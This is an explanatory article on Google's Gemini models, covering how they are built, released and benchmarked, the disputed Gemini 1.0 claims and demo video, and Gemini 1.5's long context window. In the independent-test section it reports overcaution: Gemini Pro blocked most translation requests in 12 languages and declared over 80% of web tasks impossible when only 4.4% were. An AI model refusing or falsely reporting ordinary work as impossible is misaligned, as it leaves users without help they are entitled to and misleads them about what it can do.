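# Google's Gemini models from 2023 to 2026

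## What is Gemini, and how is such a model built and released?

Gemini is a family of AI models that Google has developed since 2023. The models power a chatbot of the same name, write part of what people see in Google Search, and run in Google's office software and on Android phones. Programmers and businesses can also pay to use them through an API, which lets their own software send requests to a model and receive its replies.

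When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had no comparable chatbot open to the public, and its two laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, were developing large models separately. In April 2023, Google merged them into Google DeepMind to combine their researchers and computing power on a single line of frontier models (the most capable of their day), which became Gemini.

### Tokens and the context window

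A Gemini model works on tokens, the small chunks into which software divides everything the model receives. A short word such as "cat" is one token, and a long word is several. According to Google's guide for programmers, *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens are roughly 60 to 80 English words. An image up to 384 pixels in each dimension counts as 258 tokens, and a larger one is divided into tiles of 768 by 768 pixels that count as 258 tokens each. Audio uses 32 tokens a second and video uses 263, so an hour of video is about 947,000 tokens.

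The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both input and output. A user who wants to ask about a long document has to fit it into the window or use software that picks out the relevant parts. An hour of video nearly fills a window of one million tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro's window eventually reached two million tokens. Google put the model's capacity at two hours of video, 19 hours of audio, 60,000 lines of code or 2,000 pages of text, according to *Gemini Models*, a copy of its documentation.

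For a long time, models could write far less in one reply than they could read. Gemini 3.6 Flash, from July 2026, has a context window of a million tokens but writes at most 64,000 in one reply, according to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite*. Gemini 4 Argon raised the output limit to one million tokens, according to The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Programmers have to request the higher limit because the default is still 65,536 tokens, according to Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026).

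### How training works

The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn a sequence of tokens into a prediction. Google sets the parameters in two stages.

In pre-training, the model gets a stretch of data and has to assign a probability to every token that might come next. Training software then shifts the parameters slightly, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. Formally, it lowers a quantity called the loss:

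$$L=-\sum_t \log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position *t*. A probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. The formula has no term for grammar, facts or arithmetic, but the model learns them because they help it predict the next token.

After pre-training, a model can continue a text well but answers questions unreliably, so Google uses post-training to turn it into an assistant. Google tunes the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings may come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers also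 use reinforcement learning to train a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which Google calls thinking. These steps also use tokens, which the API counts separately from the tokens in the answer.

Google describes Gemini as natively multimodal because it trained one model on text, images, audio and video together from the start. The older approach is to train a language model and an image model separately and then connect them. The argument for training on everything together is that the model can receive a tone of voice, or the position of a line on a chart, directly rather than through a written description that leaves most of it out. A natively multimodal model may still produce only one kind of output. Argon accepts text, images, video, audio and PDF files, Franzen reported, but produces only text, and Google offers other models in the family for speech and pictures.

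### Sizes, names and distillation

Larger models tend to perform better and cost more to run, so Google releases Gemini in several sizes. The first generation had three: Ultra, the largest; Pro, in the middle; and Nano, small enough to run on a phone. Google added Flash, a fast and cheaper tier below Pro, in 2024, and later Flash-Lite, which is cheaper still. By July 2026, Google's list of models for programmers included Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, but not Ultra.

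The models differ widely in price. At the prices in Google's documentation, a job in which the model reads 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and writes 10,000 costs 5.5 cents on 3.5 Flash-Lite and 22.5 cents on 3.6 Flash. The same job costs 60 cents on Argon at the rates Google set for the period after 30 November 2026, which are double the introductory rates.

In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, rather than on raw data alone. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". Training on raw text provides one correct answer, "Canberra". The large model assigns a probability to every possible token, with most of it on "Canberra", some on "Sydney", and almost none on "banana". The small model trains to match all these probabilities, which carry more information per example than the single right answer. Google distilled Gemini 1.5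 Flash from 1.5 Pro, and the first Nano models from larger Gemini models. It builds the newest Nano, Gemini Nano 4, on Gemma 4, its family of freely downloadable models, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026). Nano 4 comes in two versions, and the smaller one runs three times as fast as the other.

Google began naming its main models after chemical elements with Gemini 4. The names don't indicate how the models rank, since argon is the heaviest of the four elements used so far but Carbon is the strongest model. Neon ranks just below Carbon, according to Impress Watch's *「Gemini 4 Neon」公開 Carbonに次ぐ性能で他社最上位に迫る新モデル* (2026). Hydrogen prioritizes speed over deep reasoning, according to Gizchina's *Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen Launches with Faster AI and Smarter Search* (2026).

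### From experiment to general availability

Google attaches a label to each model it opens to programmers. It releases experimental models to collect feedback. In its March 2025 documentation, Google warned that it might replace one experimental model with another without notice and did not guarantee that any would become permanent. A preview model may be used in a commercial product, but Google tends to set tighter request limits and can retire the model with two weeks' notice. A generally available model has full commercial support. Google also calls such a model "stable" because the version behind the name usually no longer changes.

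A model can take months to move from one release label to the next, and some never do. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared as an experimental model in March 2025, and Google Cloud, which sells the models to businesses, dates the stable version to 17 June. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced the preview of Gemini 3 Pro in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. By July 2026 Google had shut that preview down, and its successor, 3.1 Pro, was still in preview five months after release. Gemini 3.5 Flash, however, was generally available on 19 May 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a copy of Google's changelog.

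"Preview" therefore describes a model's support and stability, and is a poor guide to how many people use it. Google put Gemini 3 into its search engine on the day of release (Goldman, 2025, *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*).

With Gemini 4, Google added another step before public access. It announced Argon on 30 September 2026 but initially gave access only to approved cybersecurity partners, through the Fairwind Program. Everyone else got access on 13 October. Carbon followed the same route. According to Franzen, Google wanted to gather feedback and adjust the model's guardrails before releasing it broadly.

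A model may come with a model card, a technical report or both. A model card is a short document that describes what the model is for, its known limits and its results on a selection of tests, including safety tests. A technical report is a long paper on the design, training and evaluation of a whole model family. It usually explains how the tests were run, so outsiders can check far more when they have one. Google does not always publish a technical report at launch. When it announced Carbon, it had released neither a technical report nor a parameter count, according to Franzen. Google has a separate set of rules, the Frontier Safety Framework, for testing its strongest models for severe risks.

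### What a benchmark score means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and the score is most often the percentage that a model gets right. The score depends partly on luck. On a test with 500 tasks, the score of a model whose true success rate is 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so two models that score three points apart may be equally good. Test conditions can affect the score more than luck does. A model scores higher if it gets several attempts, can search the web or run code, or is allowed to think for longer. It also scores higher, without being more capable, if the test questions were in its training data.

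Companies also choose which tests to show. Franzen found that Google's model came first in 15 of the 17 rows in the table Google published for Carbon. On an index run by an outside firm, however, it led by one point.

Five tests recur in the history of Gemini:

- LMArena is a website on which visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, where a lead of 100 points means that people prefer a model's answer about 64% of the time. The votes measure preference, and a pleasant wrong answer can win.
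- Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions that specialists in many academic fields wrote to be hard for AI, each with a definite answer.
- SWE-bench Verified takes 500 real problems from open-source projects in the programming language Python. The model has to change the code so that tests it has not seen will pass.
- ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The model sees a few examples of an unstated rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid, a task that needs little prior knowledge.
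- The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests into one number. On version 5.0, in October 2026, Carbon scored 59, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Argon 50. Each version uses a different mix of tests, so a score from an older version tells a reader nothing about progress since.

### The generations so far

From Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 3, Google released a new numbered generation every two to ten months. The pattern became harder to follow in 2026. Google released 3.1 Pro in February, as Verdict reported, but cancelled a planned 3.5 Pro and next released models in the cheaper Flash tier. In July, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Doshi, 2026) presented three models on the same day.

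Google has released models even faster since October. It made Gemini 4 Carbon publicly available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Hydrogen followed two days later, and Google put it into its search engine worldwide the same day, according to Stein (2026), in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*. Google released Neon on 18 November, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a model for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. In its recap of the month, Google positions Carbon for complex projects and research and Hydrogen for everyday coding, according to EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026).

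The most recent releases are two voice models, Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate. According to TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026), which is credited to an AI agent, Live responds three times as fast as its predecessor and Live Translate handles more than 70 languages.

The table gives the month in which Google first announced each model. For Gemini 4, it also gives the date of public access, which fell in a later month.

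| Model or generation | Month | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2023 | First family, in three sizes: Ultra, Pro and Nano |
| 1.5 | February 2024 | Context window of one million tokens |
| 2.0 | December 2024 | Built-in use of tools |
| 2.5 | March 2025 | Thinking before answering |
| 3 | November 2025 | Stronger reasoning, coding and work as an agent |
| 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Better at complex problems |
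| 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | A Flash model for coding and long tasks with tools |
| 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Fewer tokens per task and a lower price; 3.8 Flash has since succeeded it |
| 4 Argon | September 2026 (public in October) | Output of up to one million tokens |
| 4 Carbon | October 2026 (public in November) | Stronger at cybersecurity and long tasks |
| 4 Hydrogen | November 2026 | Speed ahead of deep reasoning |
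| 4 Neon | November 2026 | Complex coding and analysis at a lower cost |
| 4 Live | December 2026 | Faster spoken replies |

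## Did Gemini 1.0 match the claims Google made for it?

Gemini 1.0 matched some of Google's claims. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which no rival had equalled before. But Google also claimed that Ultra was ahead on almost every test and was the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The MMLU result depended on an unusual way of choosing answers, and GPT-4 scored higher under the ordinary methods. Outsiders could check little of this for two months, because Google released the weaker Pro model first, in December 2023. Much stronger models have long since replaced all of these.

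### A launch without the largest model

Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023. According to *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), Google's chatbot Bard began using Gemini Pro the same day, in English and in more than 170 countries and territories. Google also put Gemini Nano on its Pixel 8 Pro phone, where it summarized voice recordings and suggested replies to messages. Programmers could use Pro from 13 December.

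Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Ultra would come out later because Google was still running safety checks, some by outside testers who try to provoke harmful answers, and tuning the model with human feedback. Google would give it first to selected customers, developers and safety experts, and then to other developers and businesses early in 2024.

The launch post advertised Ultra's scores, but the public got Pro. In Understanding AI's *Google Gemini and the future of large language models*, the reviewer couldn't try Gemini on pictures and sound because Bard still accepted only text. The reviewer judged Pro roughly comparable to GPT-3.5, a generation behind GPT-4.

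Google published a technical report at launch, *Gemini* (2023), which covers the models' design, tests and safety work. All three sizes had a context window of 32,768 tokens. Google's researchers tested it by placing labelled values at the start of a long text, adding filler and asking for one of the values. Ultra returned the right one 98% of the time. Nano came in two versions, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters. Google did not disclose how many parameters Ultra had or how much computation its training took.

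### The count of 30 out of 32

Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Ultra exceeded the best existing results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. In the technical report, Google broke that total down into 10 of 12 benchmarks for text, 9 of 9 for images, 6 of 6 for video and 5 of 5 for speech.

Google had not tested Ultra on speech, however. The report's audio section gives results only for Pro and the smaller Nano, and Google wrote there that it expected Ultra to do better. Without the five speech tests, Ultra's total falls from 30 of 32 to 25 of 27.

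One of Pro's speech results also depended heavily on its training data. On FLEURS, a test in 62 languages, Pro got 7.6% of words wrong after training on the test's own training set. A version trained without that data got 15.8% wrong, which was still better than OpenAI's Whisper (17.6%) but worse than Google's own earlier speech model (11.8%).

Two of the nine image results need a qualification too. An older Google model, PaLI-X, had scored higher than Ultra on questions about science diagrams (81.4% against 79.5%) and about everyday photographs (86.1% against 77.8%). Google left these scores out of the count because its researchers had tuned PaLI-X on each task, while Ultra saw no examples. That distinction is reasonable, but it means Ultra led only among general models on those two tests. Counting specialized models, Ultra led on at most 23 of 27 tests. The number may be lower, since Google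 compared the video results only with models that had seen few examples or none.

The two text benchmarks that Ultra lost were a summarization test, on which Google's older PaLM 2 scored higher, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Ultra scored 87.8% on HellaSwag and GPT-4 95.3%. Google's researchers found that a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to HellaSwag's training questions raised Ultra's score to 96.0%, in a slightly different test set-up. They reported the lower score and warned that training data can easily distort scores on such benchmarks.

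Several of Ultra's wins over GPT-4 were very small. Ultra scored 53.2% to GPT-4's 52.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 83.6% to 83.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. On 150 newer competition questions, Ultra solved 32% and GPT-4 solved 30%, a difference of three questions.

In other cases the two models worked under different conditions:

- On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Ultra scored 94.4% by taking the most common of 32 answers. Google wrote that the previous best, 92%, came from the same technique. In its results table, though, that score belongs to a GPT-4 that had extra training and saw five worked examples.
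- On MMMU, which has college-level questions about images, Google claimed a lead of more than five points. That lead compares Ultra's 62.4% from 32 answers with 56.8% from a single answer by GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. With one answer each, Ultra scored 59.4% and led by 2.6 points. The launch post did use the lower figure.

### The MMLU score

Google's best-known claim was that Ultra scored 90.04% on MMLU, making it the first model to beat human experts, whose score the benchmark's creators had estimated at 89.8%. Google compared this with the previous best of 86.4%, which GPT-4 had achieved by a different method. The technical report also has the figures for a fairer comparison, split between its main table and an appendix.

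| How the model chose its answer | Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer, both measured by Google | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| One answer after five examples (OpenAI's figure for GPT-4) | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoning chains alone | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 reasoning chains with uncertainty routing | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 led in three of the four rows. When each model gave a single answer, GPT-4's lead was 2.7 points using OpenAI's figure and almost nothing using Google's own measurement.

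Uncertainty routing, in full "uncertainty-routed chain of thought", was a method that Google introduced with Gemini. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The method has four steps:

1. The model works through the question 32 times. Each run involves some randomness, so the reasoning and the answer can differ.
2. A program counts how many runs ended in each answer.
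3. If the share of the most common answer is above a set threshold, that answer is final.
4. Otherwise the program ignores the votes and uses the answer the model considers most likely when it responds directly, without any written reasoning.

If *n<sub>a</sub>* is the number of votes for answer *a*, *k* the number of runs and *τ* the threshold, the final answer is

$$\hat a=\begin{cases}\arg\max_a n_a & \text{if } \max_a n_a/k>\tau\\ a_{\text{direct}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

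Suppose a question asks how long a ball thrown straight up at 20 metres per second takes to return to the hand if gravity slows it by 10 metres per second every second. The choices are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and the right answer is 4. If the threshold is 60% and 24 of the 32 runs end in "4 seconds", the program accepts that answer because its share is 75%.

Now suppose that many runs leave out the way down, and the votes are 13 for 2 seconds, 12 for 4 seconds, 5 for 1 second and 2 for 8 seconds. A plain majority vote would pick 2 seconds, which is wrong. But 13 of 32 is only 41%, so the program uses the model's direct answer instead. This corrects the error if the direct answer is "4 seconds", but gains nothing if the direct answer is also wrong.

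Google applied the same procedure to GPT-4 and tuned the threshold for each model separately, on questions set aside for that purpose. The last row of the table is therefore a fair comparison, and Ultra scored higher. Routing helped one model a lot and the other hardly at all, which needs explaining.

The third and fourth rows can differ only on questions where the 32 runs disagreed. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so Ultra's five-point improvement means that falling back to its direct answer produced a net gain of about 700 correct answers. GPT-4 gained nothing noticeable from the fallback, because reasoning and voting alone had already raised its score by three points, compared with one point for Ultra. One plausible explanation is that Ultra had about as much knowledge as GPT-4 but reasoned less reliably when it wrote out its steps.

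The claim about human experts is weaker still. Ultra beat them by 0.24 points, or about 34 questions, and the standard error on a test of this size is about 0.25 points. Under each of the other three methods, Ultra scored about five or six points below the experts. The method that put Ultra ahead also takes a lot of computation, since it needs 32 long answers and sometimes a direct one for each multiple-choice question.

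### The "Hands-on with Gemini" video

Many people first saw Gemini in a video Google released at launch. In it, a person draws, handles objects and asks questions aloud, and Gemini seems to watch and reply immediately. The video had 1.6 million views when the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

In a Bloomberg Opinion column that Deccan Herald also ran, Parmy Olson reported that Google's video demonstration of Gemini did not take place in real time or by voice. A Google spokesperson told Olson that the company had used still frames from the footage and typed prompts, and Google confirmed this to the BBC.

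Stills were a normal way to give Gemini video. For the video benchmarks in the technical report, Google's researchers fed the model 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip. The trouble with the demonstration was that typed hints did part of the work, and viewers could not see them. The BBC compared three scenes with what Google had actually done:

- A person squeezes a rubber duck, and Gemini seems to work out from the squeak what the duck is made of. Google had shown the model a photograph and then typed that the duck squeaks when squeezed.
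- Gemini seems to follow a ball hidden under one of three moving cups. Google had told it where the ball started and shown it stills of each swap.
- The person puts down a world map and asks for an idea for a game, and Gemini seems to invent one in which it gives clues and the player points at a country. Google had typed out the rules of the game and an example of how to play it.

Google had disclosed part of this. The video's YouTube description stated that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity". The opening of the video mentions showing Gemini "a series of images", as BGR pointed out. But someone who read the disclaimer would have learned only that the real replies were slower and longer, and could still have believed that Gemini was hearing speech. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post for programmers published the same day, included the full prompts.

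Oriol Vinyals, who led Gemini's technical work with Jeffrey Dean, replied on 7 December that all the prompts and outputs were real, though shortened. He wrote that the video showed what products built with Gemini "could look like" and that Google had made it "to inspire developers", according to Techworm's copy of his post. Four days later, Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of Bard, called the video "completely real" at a conference, Fortune (2023) reported.

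These replies mostly did not address the complaint, which was about how the model received its input and how fast it answered. They are also hard to reconcile with the map scene, where the request a viewer hears differs from the instructions Google typed. Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* compared the video to a cinematic trailer for a game.

The abilities in Chen's post were real and fairly impressive for 2023. When Chen showed Gemini three photographs of a hand one at a time, it described an open palm, a person knocking on a door and a sign for the number two. Given all three together with the hint that this was a game, it answered "rock, paper, scissors". It also recognized *The Matrix* from stills of someone acting out a scene, guessed that a vanished coin had been palmed, and turned a drawing of a guitar, drums and a palm tree into a search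 for reggae.

In the cup game, after Chen gave Gemini two worked examples of a swap, it handled a new one. Chen admitted that it sometimes failed, particularly when two empty cups changed places. The post also showed Gemini producing pictures of crochet animals to match two balls of yarn, a feature Google did not include in the first public version. The BBC concluded that these abilities were very similar to GPT-4's, and Olson noted that users could reproduce many of them with ChatGPT.

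The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertising, later opened an inquiry into the video as part of its routine monitoring. Google voluntarily unlisted the video, which removed it from YouTube's search results, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024).

### An independent test of Gemini Pro

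Researchers outside Google could test Pro as soon as the API opened. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo and with Mixtral, a freely downloadable model, in tests run between 11 and 22 December 2023. The team, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, used ten text-only datasets and gave every model the same prompts. They took one answer per question, because sampling many would have cost too much, and published their code and results.

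Google had reported that Pro beat GPT-3.5, but Akter and colleagues found the opposite on every English-language task. The table compares the two accounts.

| Test | Pro (Google) | GPT-3.5 (Google) | Pro (Akter and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (Akter and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo (Akter and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 71.8% | 70% | 65.2% | 67.8% | 80.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 75.0% | 66.6% | 67.5% | 71.0% | 83.9% |
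| GSM8K | 86.5% | 57.1% | 76.4% | 78.0% | 92.7% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 67.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 74.4% | 76.8% |

Differences in testing explain part of the gap. Google gave Pro 32 attempts per question on GSM8K. Akter and colleagues also tested the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo current in December 2023, which may have been better than the one behind Google's figures. It scored 26 points higher on HumanEval than GPT-3.5 did in Google's table. A customer choosing between the two models that month would have got the current version, at the same price per token as Pro.

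The same test casts doubt on one of Ultra's wins. Google reported that Ultra scored 74.4% on HumanEval and GPT-4 scored 67.0%, taking GPT-4's score from an earlier report. GPT-4 Turbo, the newer version, scored 76.8% in the independent test. HumanEval has only 164 problems and the prompts differed, so this result doesn't clearly show that GPT-4 Turbo is better than Ultra, but it suggests that Google compared Ultra with an outdated score.

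The researchers also found that Pro chose the last option, D, far too often on MMLU. It was especially poor at keeping track of objects that change hands. In one problem, three friends swap books three times, and Pro lost track at the second swap. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, Pro completed 7.1% of the tasks, compared with 8.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 14.9% for GPT-4 Turbo. When told that some tasks might be impossible, it declared more than 80% of the tasks impossible, though only 4.4% were.

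Pro did best at translation from English. It beat both OpenAI models in five of the eight languages where it usually gave an answer, including Ukrainian, Latvian and Romanian. In the other 12 languages, it blocked more than half of the requests. Akter and colleagues concluded that Pro outperformed GPT-4 Turbo wherever it responded, but in their results GPT-4 Turbo averaged slightly higher across those eight languages, at 54.0 out of 100 to Pro's 53.3. Pro's average was lower because it scored 11 points behind GPT-4 Turbo in Magahi, a language spoken in northern India.

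The researchers warned that their results depended on the prompts they chose, and that OpenAI's models seemed less sensitive to small changes in wording. They had not checked whether the test questions were in any model's training data. With other prompts, or with several answers per question, Pro might have overtaken GPT-3.5 Turbo. It trailed GPT-4 Turbo by much more, at least 15 points on all four tests in the table.

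### Ultra reaches the public

On 8 February 2024, Google renamed Bard to Gemini and released Ultra in a paid service called Gemini Advanced. The service cost $20 a month as part of a Google One subscription, according to Fortune (2024).

Users could now compare Ultra with GPT-4 for themselves. In Understanding AI's *Gemini Advanced is not that advanced*, a reviewer asked both chatbots whether a pound of bricks or two pounds of feathers weighs more. Gemini Advanced answered as if it were the familiar trick question about a pound of each, saying that they weigh the same. ChatGPT correctly answered that the feathers weigh more.

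Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who had early access, was more favourable. In a review quoted by Willison (2024), he wrote that no other model had come close to GPT-4 for well over a year, and that there were now two advanced models to study.

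## How did Gemini 1.5 handle a million tokens, and how well did it use them?

Gemini 1.5 Pro could find a single fact almost anywhere in a million tokens of text, about thirty times as much as Gemini 1.0 could take in. It did much worse when it had to find many facts at once, or when the question and the passage that answered it shared no words. Google has not explained how it made the context window this long. OpenAI and Anthropic have since matched its length, and models from all three companies still lose accuracy well before their windows are full.

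### From 128,000 tokens to two million

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024, a week after releasing 1.0 Ultra. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Our next-generation model* that the mid-sized model performed about as well as Ultra with less computation. Its standard context window was 128,000 tokens, but a limited group of programmers and businesses could try a window of one million. The longest windows among rivals were 200,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and 128,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to The Digital Insider's *Google launches Gemini 1.5 with ‘experimental’ 1M token context*.

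Google demonstrated the window by having the model answer questions about the 402-page transcript of the Apollo 11 mission. Google also gave it a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton and a simple line drawing of one scene, which the model identified.

In May, Google added the cheaper 1.5 Flash. Like 1.5 Pro, it had a window of one million tokens, and developers could join a waiting list for a version of Pro with two million, according to Google's *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models*. Google opened the larger window to all developers on 27 June. Kilpatrick, Basu Mallick and Kofman (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Pro 2M context window, code execution capabilities, and Gemma 2*, acknowledged that using a longer window can cost more. Google charged $7 per million input tokens for long prompts, so each question about a full million-token prompt cost $7 for the input alone.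 Google offered context caching to reduce the cost of reusing the same material across several questions.

### Why a long context is costly

Gemini is a transformer, a network of stacked layers in which each token draws information from the tokens before it. This step, attention, is what makes long inputs expensive. In every layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, and the better the match, the more of the earlier token's value it mixes in. In "The dog chased the ball until it got tired", the query for "it" should match the key for "dog" better than the key for "ball". Formally, the result for token *i* is

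$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of each query and key, and the weights *a* for one token add up to 1.

The model needs a weight for every pair of tokens, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 32,000 tokens, roughly the limit of Gemini 1.0, has about 512 million pairs. A text of one million tokens is 31 times as long but has 500 billion pairs, about 977 times as many. The rest of the network processes each token separately, so its work grows 31-fold.

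Memory is a separate problem. To write each new token, the model needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, so the software stores them rather than computing them again. Google has not published Gemini's dimensions, but a hypothetical model shows the scale. Suppose it has 60 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of 128 dimensions, and uses 2 bytes per number. Counting both keys and values, each token takes

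$$2\times 60\times 8\times 128\times 2\ \text{bytes}=245{,}760\ \text{bytes}$$

That comes to 7.9 GB for 32,000 tokens and about 246 GB for a million. A leading AI chip of the time had 80 GB of memory, so one user's prompt would have filled three such chips, leaving no room for the model.

*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) lists ways to reduce these demands, including ring attention, which spreads one long text over many chips, and sparse attention, which skips most of the pairs. Google uses a version of sparse attention in Gemma 4. In one Gemma 4 model, five out of six layers use only the previous 1,024 tokens, according to ApX, a site that lists AI model specifications. If 50 of the 60 layers in the hypothetical model did the same, a million tokens would take about 41 GB of memory instead of 246 GB.

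### Mixture-of-experts and what Google did not disclose

Pichai and Hassabis credited much of the efficiency of Gemini 1.5 to a mixture-of-experts architecture. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the parameters of every layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of a layer consists of many smaller networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If *T* is the set of experts that the router picks for token *x*, and *g* is the weight it gives each one, the output is

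$$y=\sum_{i\in T}g_i\,E_i(x)$$

The model does not run the other experts on that token. Google has not published the figures for Gemini 1.5, but the Gemma 4 model gives an idea of how much computation this saves. It has 128 experts and uses 8 at a time. About 15% of its parameters (3.8 billion of 25.2 billion) are active for any one token, according to NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT*, which documents a model built on Gemma 4. Google kept the approach in later generations, including Gemini 3 Pro, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*.

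Mixture-of-experts reduces the computation needed for each token, but it doesn't change the number of attention pairs or the stored keys and values, so it can't by itself explain the jump to a million tokens. Pichai and Hassabis wrote only that the jump came from "a series of machine learning innovations". Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 mentions changes to the architecture without describing them. Google did not disclose the model's number of layers, experts or parameters, its attention design, or the length of its training texts, so outsiders could only measure the results.

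### Finding needles in a haystack

Google's main evidence was the needle-in-a-haystack test. A researcher places a short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack), asks the model to find it, and repeats this with different text lengths and needle positions. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the needle 99% of the time in texts of up to one million tokens. Google also ran research tests with up to ten million tokens, where recall was still more than 99% according to the technical report, but it never offered customers a window that large.

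The report also describes a harder version in which the model had to return 100 needles from the same text in a single reply. At one million tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro returned a little over 60% of them. A lawyer could have used the model to find one particular clause in a pile of contracts, but would have had to check the pile again if they needed every clause on liability.

Even the single needle is easier to find than most facts in real documents. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) notes that the needle stands out because it has nothing to do with the text around it. The paper introduced a test in which readers of novels write pairs of nearly identical claims about a book, one true and one false, and the model has to tell them apart.

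### Learning Kalamang from a book

Google tested 1.5 Pro on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The model could have learned almost nothing about Kalamang in training, so it had to rely on the prompt. The prompt contained a grammar book of about 500 pages and a word list. It also contained 375 pairs of sentences in Kalamang and English, according to *Cartridges* (2025), which used the same benchmark. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that 1.5 Pro learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

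The person was a real learner Tanzer and colleagues had recruited when they built the benchmark. The learner scored 57.0 into Kalamang and 51.6 into English on chrF, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters it shares with a reference translation. The best model in their original tests, which predated Gemini 1.5, scored 45.8 and 44.7.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, found several weaknesses in the comparison. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the learner could pick up Kalamang from them while translating. Google's human ratings came from the same learner, who was not fluent and was also judging their own work.

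Aycock and colleagues mainly wanted to know which part of the grammar book the model had learned from. A grammar book contains explanations, such as how the language marks an object, and example sentences with translations. They separated the two and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash rather than Pro, which would have cost too much. They scored the results with chrF++, a stricter measure that also takes word order into account.

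| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The whole book, a word list and extra sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The same without the book's explanations | 40.7 | 46.6 |

The explanations make up about four fifths of the book, but adding them to the examples raised the score by three points in one translation direction and not at all in the other. Aycock and colleagues attribute the three-point gain to vocabulary, because the full book contains more of the test's words than the examples alone do. They also trained a small translation model on the examples for an hour on one chip, and it scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Flash with the whole book.

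Flash is a weaker model than Pro, and Pro may have got more out of the explanations. Even so, the result suggests that Gemini 1.5 translated mostly by looking up similar sentences, whereas a human student would also apply the rules. Translating a language it had not known was still new and useful.

### From finding to reasoning

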